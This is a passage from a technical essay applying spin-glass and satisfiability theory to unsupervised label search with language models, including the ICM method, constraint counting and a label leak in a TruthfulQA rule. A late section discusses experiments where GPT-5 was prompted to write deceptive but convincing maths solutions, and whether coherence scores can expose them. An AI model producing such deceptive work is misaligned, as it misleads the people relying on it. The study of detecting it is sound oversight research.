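where $c$ is the average number of links per member. With $c_{\text{in}} = 5$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 1$, the difference is 4 and the threshold is 3.46, so an algorithm can find the groups. With $c_{\text{in}} = 4$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 2$, the average is still three links, two of them inside the member's own group. The difference is now only 2, and no method can do better than guessing, although the groups really exist. Mathematicians have since proved this threshold for two groups.

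Other planted problems have a third regime in between, so there are three altogether:

- **Impossible:** the interactions don't contain enough information to do better than chance.
- **Hard:** the information is there, but no known efficient algorithm can extract it.
- **Easy:** an efficient algorithm recovers labels that overlap with the truth.

The main argument against the view that searches get trapped is that the card game and the two equal groups have no hard regime. If label search resembled these models, it would fail only when the language model's predictions contained too little information about the truth, and then no better search could help.

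The argument is limited because "easy" means that a search can find labels better than chance, not that it can find the labelling with the best score. Zdeborová and Krzakala explain that estimating each label at the temperature implied by the error rate is easier than finding the ground state, which typically lies in a glassy region full of traps. A search that keeps lowering the temperature to maximise its score, as ICM does, may therefore be solving a harder problem than it needs to. The errors in these models are also independent, whereas in a real dataset a rival concept would push many labels the same wrong way.

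### What makes a planted problem hard

A hard regime can appear when interactions involve three or more items. To see why, suppose every item has 100 constraints, all correct. A two-way constraint specifies whether two labels match, and a three-way constraint specifies the product of three labels. Each item takes the label that most of its constraints favour, given the current labels of the other items.

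If the current labels have overlap $m$ with the truth, a two-way constraint votes for the correct label with probability $(1+m)/2$. A three-way constraint votes correctly only if the two other labels are both right or both wrong, which has probability $(1+m^2)/2$. When $m$ is small, this is much closer to chance. The table shows the accuracy after one round of voting in this toy model.

| Accuracy before | Two-way constraints | Three-way constraints |
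|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 54% | 50.0% |
| 55% | 84% | 54% |
| 60% | 98% | 66% |
| 70% | almost 100% | 95% |

Random labels on 10,000 items typically have an accuracy about half a percentage point above or below 50%. Two-way constraints amplify that small difference, and three-way constraints erase it. With three-way constraints, the labels improve only if they start above about 56%. A search that starts from random labels therefore gets no hint of where the truth lies, although the truth satisfies every constraint. (If every constraint is reliable, linear algebra can solve this particular problem without any search. A few wrong constraints are enough to ruin that method.)

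*Circumventing spin glass traps by microcanonical spontaneous symmetry breaking* (Zhou and Liao, 2021) describes how simulated annealing gets trapped in planted models with interactions among three or more spins. As the temperature falls, the system should jump to the planted labelling, but the barrier to that jump grows in proportion to the number of items, $N$. The system therefore stays disordered, then falls into one of exponentially many glassy states and remains there for a time exponential in $N$.

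One proposed remedy is to stop the descent early. When each item has ten three-way constraints, the traps form once a labelling satisfies about 78% of them. Among labellings that satisfy between 70% and 78%, those resembling the truth vastly outnumber the rest, so a random walk held in that range will eventually find them without meeting a trap. This still takes time exponential in $N$, which makes the simple version practical only for fairly small systems.

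More than two label classes can have the same effect. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing*, gave each of 100,000 points one of five hidden colours and linked random pairs of points with different colours. The search had to recover the colours from the links. The outcome depended on the average number of links per point:

| Links per point | Outcome |
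|---|---|
| Below 13.2 | The links contain too little information |
| 13.2 to 16 | The information is there, but no known efficient algorithm finds the colours |
| 16 to about 18 | Belief propagation succeeds, and annealing gets trapped |
| Above about 18 | Annealing succeeds too |

Between 16 and 18, the trapped searches ended with an overlap of about zero with the hidden colours, so they had recovered no information about them. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi explain this by comparing the temperature at which random colours become unstable and the search starts to move towards the hidden colours with the temperature at which glassy traps appear. The outcome depends on which temperature the search reaches first as it cools. Once the search is in a trap, the surrounding barriers are too high for it to reach the hidden colours, even though they have lower energy.

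Two of their other results are more encouraging. With 17 links per point, annealing failed on 100,000 points but always succeeded on 1,000 and 10,000. Datasets for label search are often that small, so a threshold calculated for infinitely large systems may be too pessimistic. They also tried cooling several copies of the system together, with a reward for agreeing. Two copies were enough to recover the colours in nine of ten large problems with 17 links. Their explanation is that the truth has a much wider basin than any single trap, so copies that have to stay close together are more likely to meet there. This would be fairly easy to try in label search, though it would also favour a false labelling with a wide basin.

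True/False labels don't necessarily rule out this kind of hardness, because constraints can create extra classes. If a question has five candidate answers and exactly one is correct, its five True/False labels behave like one label with five possible values.

Such traps probably occur beyond these examples. *Glassy nature of the hard phase in inference problems* (2018) finds exponentially many glassy states in the hard regime of several models. The researchers expect the same wherever the overlap between the best estimate and the truth jumps as the information increases.

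### Gaps between good labellings

The failure of every known algorithm doesn't prove that no algorithm can succeed. The strongest general proofs rely on the overlap gap property, which the mathematician David Gamarnik describes in *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021). A problem has this property if any two nearly optimal solutions are either very similar or very different.

A gap can cause a program to fail if its output changes only slightly when its input does. Suppose we turn one random dataset into an unrelated one in many small steps and run the program at each step. The answers change gradually, but the first and last are very different, so at some step the program must return an answer at an intermediate distance from the first. If the gap persists along the whole path, no nearly optimal solution exists at that distance, so the program must have failed at one of the steps.

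*Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) uses gaps of this kind in spin glasses with higher-order interactions to rule out several classes of algorithm, including Langevin dynamics, a search that moves downhill with random disturbances. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model probably has no such gap, which would explain why Montanari's algorithm can get so close to the model's ground state.

A gap within a single dataset isn't enough to make a search hard. In the earlier example of two unrelated concepts, the best labellings would be far apart if both concepts were equally strong, yet a quick search easily reaches one of them. The proof requires the gap to persist as the dataset changes. It also concerns reaching a nearly optimal score, which a search can do without finding the truth.

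### Which kind of problem does a language model pose?

Whether label search has a hard regime therefore depends on how the labels in a prompt combine to influence a prediction. The interactions are pairwise if the labels' effects add, and higher-order if the effect of one label depends on the others. No published measurement seems to settle which kind dominates.

Reversing every label changes the sign of a product of three labels, so a model that responds only to whether labels agree can't have three-way interactions. It can have four-way interactions, whose pull towards the truth near chance is even weaker than that of three-way ones. Any pairwise interactions matter most near chance, because $m$ is much larger than $m^2$ or $m^3$ when $m$ is small. A model with strong higher-order interactions could therefore still pose an easy problem if its pairwise interactions were strong enough to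 get the search started.

There is some reason to think that it might not be. Imagine an ideal predictor that considers two explanations for the labels in its prompt equally likely at first: they follow a certain concept with 95% reliability, or they are random. After $N$ labels that have overlap $m$ with the concept, the log-odds in favour of the concept are

$$N\,(1.47\,m - 0.83).$$

This is positive only if $m$ is above 0.56, meaning that more than 78% of the labels follow the concept. If 256 items are labelled at random, a typical overlap is about 0.06 and the log-odds are around $-189$. The predictor then puts almost all its weight on the labels being random and gives every label a probability of about 50%. About 64 labels would have to change to match the concept before the predictor gave it substantial weight, and until then no single change noticeably improves the score. The search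 is stuck on a plateau, even if the concept is true and its labelling has by far the best score.

Starting with eight random labels works much better. By chance, at least six of the eight match the concept in 14% of cases. The predictor then gives the matching label for the next item a probability of at least 64%, and each matching label added raises that probability further. This would explain why ICM does better starting with eight labels than with random labels on every item, although ordinary metastable states could also explain it.

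The plateau depends on the predictor having only two explanations, both extreme. If it also included concepts that the labels follow only 55% of the time, it would respond to much weaker patterns, and the landscape would slope towards the concept from the start, as it does with pairwise interactions.

To tell these cases apart, researchers could fill a prompt with golden labels from a benchmark, reverse a random share of them, and measure how strongly the model's predictions for other items lean towards the truth. If the lean grows in proportion to the overlap from zero upwards, the pairwise picture is a good guide. If it stays flat and then rises steeply, a search that starts from random labels should get trapped.

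The closest applications of spin-glass ideas to language models address other problems. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the energy of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model to explain why accuracy suddenly collapses on long, repetitive tasks. Its spins mark whether each position in the model's output is correct, so they aren't labels that a search can choose. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses spin models to combine labels from language models that act as judges. In other physics models of learning, the spins represent a network's weights, so those models describe the landscape of training. A label search keeps the weights fixed and explores a different landscape.

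Measuring how much a language model's judgements conflict is easier. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asks models to compare items in pairs and looks for the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would leave a consistent ranking. The size of that set is closely related to the number of constraints that even the best labelling must break in a frustrated system. Small changes to the prompt altered how consistent the comparisons were, so the amount of frustration in a label search may also depend on how the developer words the question.

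## How many labellings satisfy the constraints?

Counting the labellings that satisfy the logical constraints in use shows that these constraints remove very little of the choice that matters. If truth is one of only a few best-scoring labellings, something has to cut the $2^N$ possible labellings to a handful. Logical constraints are an obvious candidate because people can write them without knowing any of the answers.

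### Counting what the rules allow

The training set that Wen and colleagues took from Alpaca has 2,048 comparisons between chatbot responses. Suppose these form 1,024 mirrored pairs, each containing the claims "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Under the rule in the paper's main text, the two claims can't both be True, which allows three of the four combinations of labels. In a worked example in the appendix, they must have opposite labels, which allows two. The pairs have no items in common, so the counts multiply. The first rule allows $3^{1024}$ labellings, or about $10^{489}$, and the second allows $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$.

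Without any rule there are $2^{2048}$ labellings, and the second version halves the exponent. This only undoes the increase caused by mirroring. The dataset contains 1,024 real comparisons with two possible winners each, and all $2^{1024}$ ways to choose the winners satisfy the rule, so it doesn't help determine which response is better.

For maths problems, the rule is that two different answers to a question can't both be True. If $k$ solutions all give different answers, there are $k+1$ allowed labellings instead of $2^k$, because at most one solution can be True. Solutions that reach the same answer can both be True, so if two of four solutions agree and the other two each give a different answer, there are six allowed labellings instead of five.

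Rules that require two labels to be the same or different restrict the choice most. Once one label in a connected group is fixed, all the others follow. If the rules don't contradict each other around a loop, each group therefore has just two labellings, whatever its size.

The table shows how many yes-no decisions, or bits, each kind of rule leaves open for 2,048 items.

| Rule | Labellings per group | Bits left open |
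|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 per item | 2,048 |
| Mirrored pairs, not both True | 3 | 1,623 |
| Questions with four different answers, at most one True | 5 | 1,189 |
| Mirrored pairs, exactly one True | 2 | 1,024 |
| Groups of four linked by "same" or "different" | 2 | 512 |

Even the last row leaves $2^{512}$ labellings. Burns hoped that about one to three bits would remain.

### Which simple labellings survive

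Labelling everything False satisfies every "not both True" rule, however many there are, while labelling everything True breaks them all. On a set of maths problems where each question has one right and one wrong solution, the all-False labelling is perfectly consistent but 50% accurate.

"Exactly one True" excludes both of these labellings, but it allows any rule that scores each response and prefers the one with the higher score. For example, if the rule is "prefer the longer answer" and A is longer than B, then "A is better than B" is True and "B is better than A" is False, which satisfies the constraint. Preferring the more flattering answer or the one with more exclamation marks also satisfies it. The constraint only rules out labellings that depend on the order of the two responses, such as always preferring the first.

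Requiring the comparisons to form a ranking wouldn't exclude these scoring rules either, since every ranking can be produced by some scoring rule. With ten responses to one query, there are about 35 trillion ways to choose the winner of each pair but only 3.6 million rankings, and "longest first" is one of them. Alpaca has only two responses per query, so the requirement would exclude nothing there.

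Canavan and colleagues built a dataset in which a rival to the correct labelling is easy to see. Each maths question has one correct and one incorrect solution, and one of the two, chosen at random, has extra punctuation. Marking the solution with extra punctuation as True gives each question exactly one True label, as the correct labelling does, so no rule about the number of True labels can distinguish the two labellings.

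These constraints are unfrustrated, in the spin-glass sense that a single labelling can satisfy all of them. Three rival answers under "not both True" are unfrustrated because two of them can both be False, which the earlier triangle of three items that must all disagree did not allow. The constraints also split the dataset into small groups that don't affect one another, so a program can satisfy them one group at a time without search. Any barriers in ICM's landscape must therefore involve the language model's predictions. The choice between labellings must also depend almost entirely on those predictions.

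### What the constraints contribute

This count fits the ablation described earlier, in which removing the constraints hurt performance severely on Alpaca but only moderately on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues add that the best results without constraints were often as good as those with them, but that results varied more between runs. One would expect this if the constraints mainly block a few degenerate labellings with very high scores and have little effect on which of the rest the search picks.

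Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability enforces subtler kinds of consistency, which are probabilistic and hard to state as general rules. That may be true, but those kinds of consistency come from the model, so they offer no independent check on it.

A constraint can still raise accuracy without containing any information about the answers. Suppose a model is biased towards True whatever the claim. If a program compares the model's confidence in the two claims of a mirrored pair and labels only the more likely one True, the bias cancels out. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that training on a model's first guesses, after making them consistent in roughly this way, worked almost as well as training on golden labels for Alpaca and the maths problems, but not for TruthfulQA.

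### A rule that contained the answers

Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule they actually used counted two responses to a question as consistent if they had the same label and the same golden label, or different labels and different golden labels. In effect, this rule sorted the responses to each question into the correct two groups and left open only which group was True.

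For a question with $k$ responses, this rule cuts the $2^k$ possible labellings to two, the correct one and its reversal. With five responses, four of the five bits come from the golden labels. The rule has the same form as the "same" and "different" links in the table, but nobody could write it without knowing the answers.

The leak can help a lot. Suppose a model judges each response correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If it is also given how five responses group together, each judgement becomes a vote on which group is True, and the majority is right 84% of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of several wrong responses to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The rule requires the same label for all of them. Because they contradict one another, the model is unlikely to favour labelling them all True,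 so the search may label them all False even if the model can't identify any particular response as wrong.

This weakens the evidence from ICM's 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, which seemed to show that truth was more salient than popular misconceptions, though it is unclear by how much. If the ablation by Wen and colleagues switched off this same rule, the moderate fall in accuracy limits how much the leak can explain.

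The leak also affects how to explain the run that started with eight wrong labels and still ended with fairly good accuracy. One possible explanation was that "not both True" favours the correct labelling over its reversal. But the rule that Shrivastava and colleagues describe allows both labellings equally. If the run used that rule, the correct orientation must have come from the model's predictions, perhaps because the model tends to label true statements True.

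### Adding constraints until no solution is left

The constraints in use are sparse and simple, so richer ones might rule out more labellings. Physicists and computer scientists have studied what happens as constraints accumulate, mostly in a problem called random 3-SAT. Each constraint, called a clause, applies to three randomly chosen variables and forbids one of their eight possible combinations of values, such as True, False, True. The effect depends on the number of clauses per variable.

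Ardelius and Zdeborová (2008), in *Exhaustive enumeration unveils clustering and freezing in random 3-SAT*, listed every solution of random formulas with up to 100 variables. They put two solutions in the same cluster if a path of single-variable changes connects them without leaving the set of solutions. A variable is frozen in a cluster if it has the same value in every solution there. Together with earlier theory, their results give this picture:

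| Clauses per variable | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Below 3.86 | Almost all belong to one connected cluster |
| 3.86 to about 4.254 | They form separate clusters, and some clusters have no substantial set of frozen variables |
| About 4.254 to 4.267 | Every solution is in a cluster with many frozen variables |
| Above 4.267 | There are none |

The estimate of 4.254 has an uncertainty of 0.009, so the start of the frozen phase is barely distinguishable from the point where solutions disappear. But the estimate matches the limit of the best algorithms known at the time, which worked up to about 4.252. The number of clusters also agreed well with predictions for infinitely large formulas, which suggests that the theory behind them can be useful for datasets of realistic size.

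Mathematicians proved in 2026 that random formulas switch sharply from solvable to unsolvable at the last threshold for every clause size of three or more, settling a long-standing question. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, credit Carenini with this proof. They themselves proved that the switch for three-variable clauses comes at or below 4.26678429403, the value physicists had predicted. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) gives another proof and identifies the threshold through a formula from spin-glass theory.

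With larger clauses, the clusters go through an extra stage. Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues calculated in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems* that with four variables per clause, the solutions split into exponentially many clusters at 9.38 clauses per variable. From 9.547, a few large clusters contain most of the solutions, and above 9.93 there are no solutions. In random 3-SAT, the first two of these transitions coincide, according to *Solution space structure of random constraint satisfaction problems with growing domains* (2015).

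The stage with a few dominant clusters comes closest to the hope that only a few candidates remain. A few bits would identify the right cluster, and the labels of its frozen variables would then be known. But each cluster can still contain a huge number of solutions that differ on the unfrozen variables.

Random constraints also don't narrow the choice to a single labelling before they rule out all of them. Each clause removes an eighth of the remaining labellings on average, so a formula with 100 variables and 4.267 clauses per variable has about 230,000 solutions on average, although many such formulas have none and a few have very many. Only constraints that the true labelling is known to satisfy can keep it while excluding the others.

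### Hidden solutions that leave no trace

Real logical constraints are of this kind if the people who write them make no mistakes. The matching theoretical case is a planted problem in which every constraint is correct.

Krzakala and Zdeborová studied this for the five-colour problem of the previous section in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009). With fewer than about 13.2 links per point, a large network built around a hidden colouring has the same properties as a random network built without one. The hidden colouring is one of very many solutions, and nothing in the links distinguishes it from the others. Krzakala and Zdeborová call this quiet planting.

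As links are added, the cluster around the hidden colouring first comes to contain more solutions than exist outside it, and soon it is the only cluster left. Both changes happen within the hard range described earlier, so the constraints can determine the true labelling almost completely while there are still too few links for any known efficient search to find it.

Krzakala and Zdeborová note that their result doesn't apply to random satisfiability, where a hidden solution usually leaves a trace. Suppose someone hides a solution in a 3-SAT formula by choosing clauses at random from those the solution satisfies. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its three parts is, so seven of the eight possible clauses on any three variables qualify. For each variable, four of these seven favour its hidden value and three favour the opposite value. At 4.267 clauses per variable, giving each variable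 the value that more of its clauses favour would recover about 70% of the hidden values.

*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* removes this trace by using only clauses that both the hidden solution and its complete reversal satisfy. Six of the eight clauses qualify. For each variable, three of them favour true and three favour false, so counting them doesn't reveal the hidden value. The resulting formulas seem as hard to solve as random ones with no hidden solution.

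Requiring opposite labels in mirrored comparisons has the same symmetry. Adding more constraints of this type could therefore reduce the number of allowed labellings without indicating which label is correct for any single item. Constraints that treat True and False differently would give the search more information about individual labels. These conclusions come from the theory, and nobody seems to have tested them in label search.

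### Systems with richer logic

Some researchers have combined language models with much richer constraints than ICM uses, usually through weighted MaxSAT. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) explains that hard clauses must hold, while soft clauses have weights. The solver looks for the assignment that breaks the smallest total weight of soft clauses, and this total is an energy in the sense used here.

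In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) applied this to 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. They wrote rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "X can't be both a bird and a fish". They also treated each of the model's answers as a soft clause, weighted by the model's confidence, so the solver would change an answer only if that resolved a conflict with more weight. For example, the model's answers included that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would have conflicted with the answer that a pine is a tree.

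Consistency with the rules rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of True labels that are right with the share of true statements that are labelled True, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Before this repair, the model labelled about 98% of the true statements True, but only 54% of the statements it labelled True were true. Rules about which statements exclude each other are well suited to correcting such mistakes.

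The gain may be overstated, though, because Kassner and colleagues labelled only some statements by hand and used the same rules to infer the reference labels for the others. Enforcing the rules therefore pushed the answers towards labels that the rules had helped to produce. This problem is similar to the TruthfulQA leak but milder, since the rules came from general knowledge rather than the golden labels.

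The all-False labelling is a problem here too. It satisfies every "if X is a dog" rule, because nothing is a dog. Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the other direction to discourage it, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...", but all-False satisfies these as well, because nothing has a tail. Even with thousands of rules, only the penalty for overruling every True answer the model gave counts against it.

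The solver sometimes gained consistency by changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules together outweighed a strong one, so the solver labelled "a rat is a cat" as true.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that uses a second language model, rather than hand-written rules, to classify whether one statement implies or contradicts another. It passes these classifications to a MaxSAT solver. For example, if the first model's most likely answer for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi, the second model detects the contradiction and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

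They tested ConCoRD on the animal and plant statements and compared its estimated rules with the handwritten ones:

| Smaller question-answering model | F1 | Consistency with the handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 83.1 | 83.5% |
| With handwritten rules | 86.2 | 93.4% |
| With estimated rules (ConCoRD) | 91.4 | 92.0% |

The handwritten rules made the answers slightly more consistent but clearly less accurate than the estimated rules did. ConCoRD isn't fully unsupervised, because Mitchell and colleagues used labelled examples to set how much weight the solver gives the rules and how confident the second model must be.

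A more recent experiment shows the difference between consistency and accuracy even more clearly. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) asked models several related questions about one set of facts and used a logic solver to check whether all the answers could be true together. When they couldn't, the model revised the conflicting answers. With DeepSeek-R1, the share of consistent answer sets rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy rose only from 80% to 85%. A majority vote over 20 attempts at each question, with no solver, reached 86% accuracy even though only 63% of the answer sets were consistent.

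Richer constraints probably remove many false labellings, but the consistent labelling that remains may still contain many errors. The constraints may be more useful for spreading trusted information. When a person corrected about six wrong beliefs early in a BeliefBank run, the final F1 rose by two points beyond the effect of the corrections. A trusted label settles only one other item in a dataset of mirrored pairs, but it could settle hundreds in a large connected group.

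### The cost of richer constraints

Once constraints overlap, finding the labelling that best satisfies them can be very hard. Thagard and Verbeurgt's proof that maximising coherence is NP-hard applies to any mixture of positive and negative constraints. A special case shows why. If every constraint favours giving two items different labels, and all have equal weight, the task is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. This is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

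NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and it doesn't apply to the separate pairs and small groups that ICM uses. Mitchell and colleagues also report that a MaxSAT solver could quickly find good solutions for most of their problems. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables $n$. The new algorithm runs in subexponential time and also counts the solutions. This result describes growth for very large $n$, so the algorithm isn't necessarily practical for a dataset of 2,000 items.

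### Counting the labellings that score well

The number of consistent labellings is only an upper limit on the number of serious candidates, because the model's predictions rule out most consistent labellings. Researchers could settle the dispute between Burns and Farquhar by counting the distinct labellings that score nearly as well as the best one, and measuring how that count changes as they add real constraints, but nobody seems to have done this.

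On a small dataset, researchers could follow Ardelius and Zdeborová and check every labelling. Fifteen mirrored pairs have $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ labellings with exactly one True per pair. Computing the mutual predictability of each labelling takes 30 predictions, or about a million in total, which is feasible with a small language model. The researchers could then list the labellings that score within a chosen margin of the best and group together any that are one step apart. Each step would have to reverse both labels in a pair, because changing only one breaks the rule. They could then add constraints between pairs, such as implications from one comparison to another, and repeat the count.

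Larger datasets would need sampling. If a hundred searches from different starting points keep returning the same few labellings and their close variants, the search can probably reach only a few. If nearly all the results differ widely, it can reach many. Some of these would be poor labellings where the search got stuck, so researchers should count only those that score close to the best. If that number fell to two or three as constraints were added, researchers could use a few trusted labels to choose between them. If it kept growing exponentially with the size of the dataset, each new batch of items would need its own trusted labels.

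## Does the true labelling score best?

The true labelling usually doesn't score best, even when the model behind the score is as reliable as anyone could ask. A model is calibrated if the labels to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time. Suppose a calibrated model gives one of the two labels a probability of 80% on each of 1,000 items, and the label of one item tells it nothing about the others. The best-scoring labelling takes the more probable label every time and scores $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ nats per item. About 200 of its labels are wrong. The true labelling has the less probable label on those 200 items, so it scores

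$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

nats per item, which is 277 nats less in total. It would be the ground state only if all 1,000 guesses were right, and the probability of that is about $10^{-97}$. A search that finds the ground state has an accuracy of about 80%, and further optimisation can't raise it.

The table compares four ways to label these items.

| Labelling | Accuracy | Score per item (nats) |
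|---|---|---|
| More probable label on every item | 80% | −0.22 |
| True labels | 100% | −0.50 |
| Labels drawn at random with the model's probabilities | 68% | −0.50 |
| True labels with a random fifth reversed | 80% | −0.67 |

Calibration means that the true labelling is statistically like a random draw, so it scores the same as one. More than $10^{215}$ labellings share that score, so the search cannot identify the true one by its score.

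This kind of failure is fairly harmless. Without more information, nobody could choose labels with a higher expected accuracy than the best-scoring ones. The errors come from ordinary uncertainty rather than from a rival concept. In a real search, it therefore matters more that the best-scoring labelling is close to the truth than that the truth scores best.

### Decoding at the matching temperature

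When labels depend on one another, the best-scoring labelling may not be the most accurate guess. Suppose a calibrated model gives five items a 30% chance of all being False, and a 14% chance to each of the five labellings with exactly one False. All-False is the most probable labelling, but on average only 44% of its labels are right. Each item has a 56% chance of being True, so labelling everything True gets 56% right on average. The all-True labelling does better even though it has a probability of zero, because it usually contains only one mistake.

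Physicists know this effect from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it despite noise. In *Complex and Non-Complex Phase Structures in Models of Spin Glasses*, Nishimori describes codes in which the message is a row of spins and the sender transmits products of spins, such as $s_i s_j$. Noise flips the sign of each product with probability $p$. With products of two spins, this is the same problem as the card game described earlier. The receiver can look for the ground state, which is the single most probable message, or decode one spin at a time by comparing the total probability of all messages in which that spin is $+1$ with the total for those in which it is $-1$.

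The spin-by-spin method needs a temperature, and the right one is the temperature implied by the error rate, as in the card game. Physicists call it the Nishimori temperature, $T_p$. With an error rate of 25%, it is 1.82, measured in units of the interaction strength. If $M(T)$ is the average overlap between the decoded message and the true one, Nishimori proves that

$$M(T) \le M(T_p)$$

for every temperature $T$, including zero, which corresponds to the ground state. The reason is simple. At $T_p$, the Gibbs distribution gives each message its correct probability in the light of the noisy products. The overlap counts correct spins one by one, so choosing the more probable value of each spin maximises it on average.

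In one worked case, *Statistical mechanics of image restoration and error-correcting codes* finds the highest overlap at a decoding temperature of 0.649, the matching value. *Maximum-Entropy Inference with a Programmable Annealer* (2015) confirms this optimum by comparing theoretical error rates at many temperatures with the rate at zero temperature. *Simulated Quantum Annealing with Two All-to-All Connectivity Schemes* (2016) explains intuitively that, with enough noise, the correct message most likely has a higher energy than the ground state, and that sampling at the matching temperature takes such messages into account.

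If the energy is the negative log-probability of the whole labelling in nats, the matching temperature for a calibrated language model is 1. ICM runs at a much lower temperature, equivalent to 0.2 nats or less, although the comparison is rough because ICM doesn't sample from a Gibbs distribution.

A fairly simple alternative, based on the physics, is to resample the labels many times at a temperature of 1 and give each item its most frequent label. Nobody seems to have tried this in label search. If a labelling and its reversal were equally probable, the votes would cancel in a long run, so something would have to fix the orientation first. An overconfident model would also need a temperature above 1, and it is hard to know how far above without golden labels. Engineers have the same problem when they don't know how noisy a channel is. *Code optimization, frozen glassy phase and improved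 decoding algorithms* (2014) uses the ground state in that case, so searching for the best score is a reasonable fallback.

### How close ICM comes to golden labels

The main evidence that high-scoring labellings lie near the truth is the performance of models trained on them. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on labels from ICM and on labels from other sources, and measured their accuracy on new items:

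| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (checking maths solutions) | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% |
| Alpaca (comparing chatbot responses) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |

On the three tasks with golden labels for training, ICM came within about one percentage point of the accuracy those labels gave. It beat the human labels on Alpaca, but they were an easier standard because each training label came from only one person, while each test label was a majority vote of four. With no examples, the pretrained models were only about 48% accurate on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca.

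Model size seems to matter. On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter model matched golden labels and an 8-billion-parameter model fell moderately short of them, though the consistency rule used there leaked information from the golden labels.

These figures measure the trained models, not the labels themselves. If a pretrained model can ignore wrong labels in its training data, mediocre labels might do as well as golden ones. To check this, Wen and colleagues made label sets as accurate as ICM's but with random errors, and used both kinds as examples in prompts. ICM's labels always did substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect that these labels agree better with the model's understanding of what is correct.

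The calibrated example supports this explanation. Its best-scoring labels score −0.22 nats per item and the randomly damaged true labels score −0.67, although both are 80% accurate. Random errors also fall on items that the model would have judged correctly, so the model has to predict labels from examples that contradict its own judgments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ICM finds labels that fit the model's judgments. It doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from uncertainty or from a consistent misunderstanding, since both would produce labels that fit those judgments better than random errors do.

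A larger test gave more mixed results. Wen and colleagues used the scalable variant of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between responses. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score responses while training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels on average, but did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

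The shortfall in ICM's labels is clearer in the reward models. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons, human labels gave a better reward model on average than ICM's labels did. On two difficult test sets, most reward models were close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM's labels evidently lacked something useful that the human labels contained. The true labelling may have scored worse than the one ICM found, or the search may have missed it.

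### Honest and deceptive mathematics

Qiu and colleagues tested more directly whether coherence distinguishes true answers from false ones. They had GPT-5 solve problems from HARDMath, a benchmark of difficult applied mathematics, either honestly or under instructions to write "incorrect but convincing" solutions. They grouped the solutions into collections of about five on closely related topics. A 0.6-billion-parameter language model, far too weak to follow the mathematics, then scored each collection in two ways.

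One score summed the log-probabilities of the solutions, each judged alone. Deceptive solutions scored higher, so they fooled the weak model. The other score measured how much more probable the solutions became when the model was given them together, and honest solutions did better on it. Qiu and colleagues explain that a deceptive argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with other work on the same topic.

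The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that honest solutions are more coherent overall. Coherence is the sum of the two scores, and one score favoured the honest solutions while the other favoured the deceptive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest collection has a log-probability of −1,000 when the model evaluates each solution alone, and gains 60 when the model evaluates them together. A deceptive collection has −950 and gains 30. The honest solutions support each other more, but their coherence is −940, compared with −920 for the deceptive ones, so a search that maximised coherence would choose the deceptive collection. Maximising only the gain might work better, but that isn't the method Qiu and colleagues analyse.

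They also acknowledge that their deceptive solutions came from a prompt, so it is unclear whether the same signal would appear in deception that arose naturally or through adversarial training. They argue that an adversary who made its answers jointly plausible across many related questions would in effect have to be truthful. This seems too strong, because five solutions that share one wrong theory are harder to detect than five with unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov's small models gave a consistent false rule about as much probability as the correct one when both were equally common in the training data.

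Some high-coherence answers may also be inaccurate. When Qiu and colleagues resampled a model's answers to maths problems using only its current answers as examples, some preliminary runs collapsed. They suspect the sampling had moved into a narrow region of high coherence and low accuracy. Mixing in samples based on the initial examples reduced the problem. However, they report the answers' accuracy but not their coherence, so their explanation is unconfirmed.

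### Cues that compete with the truth

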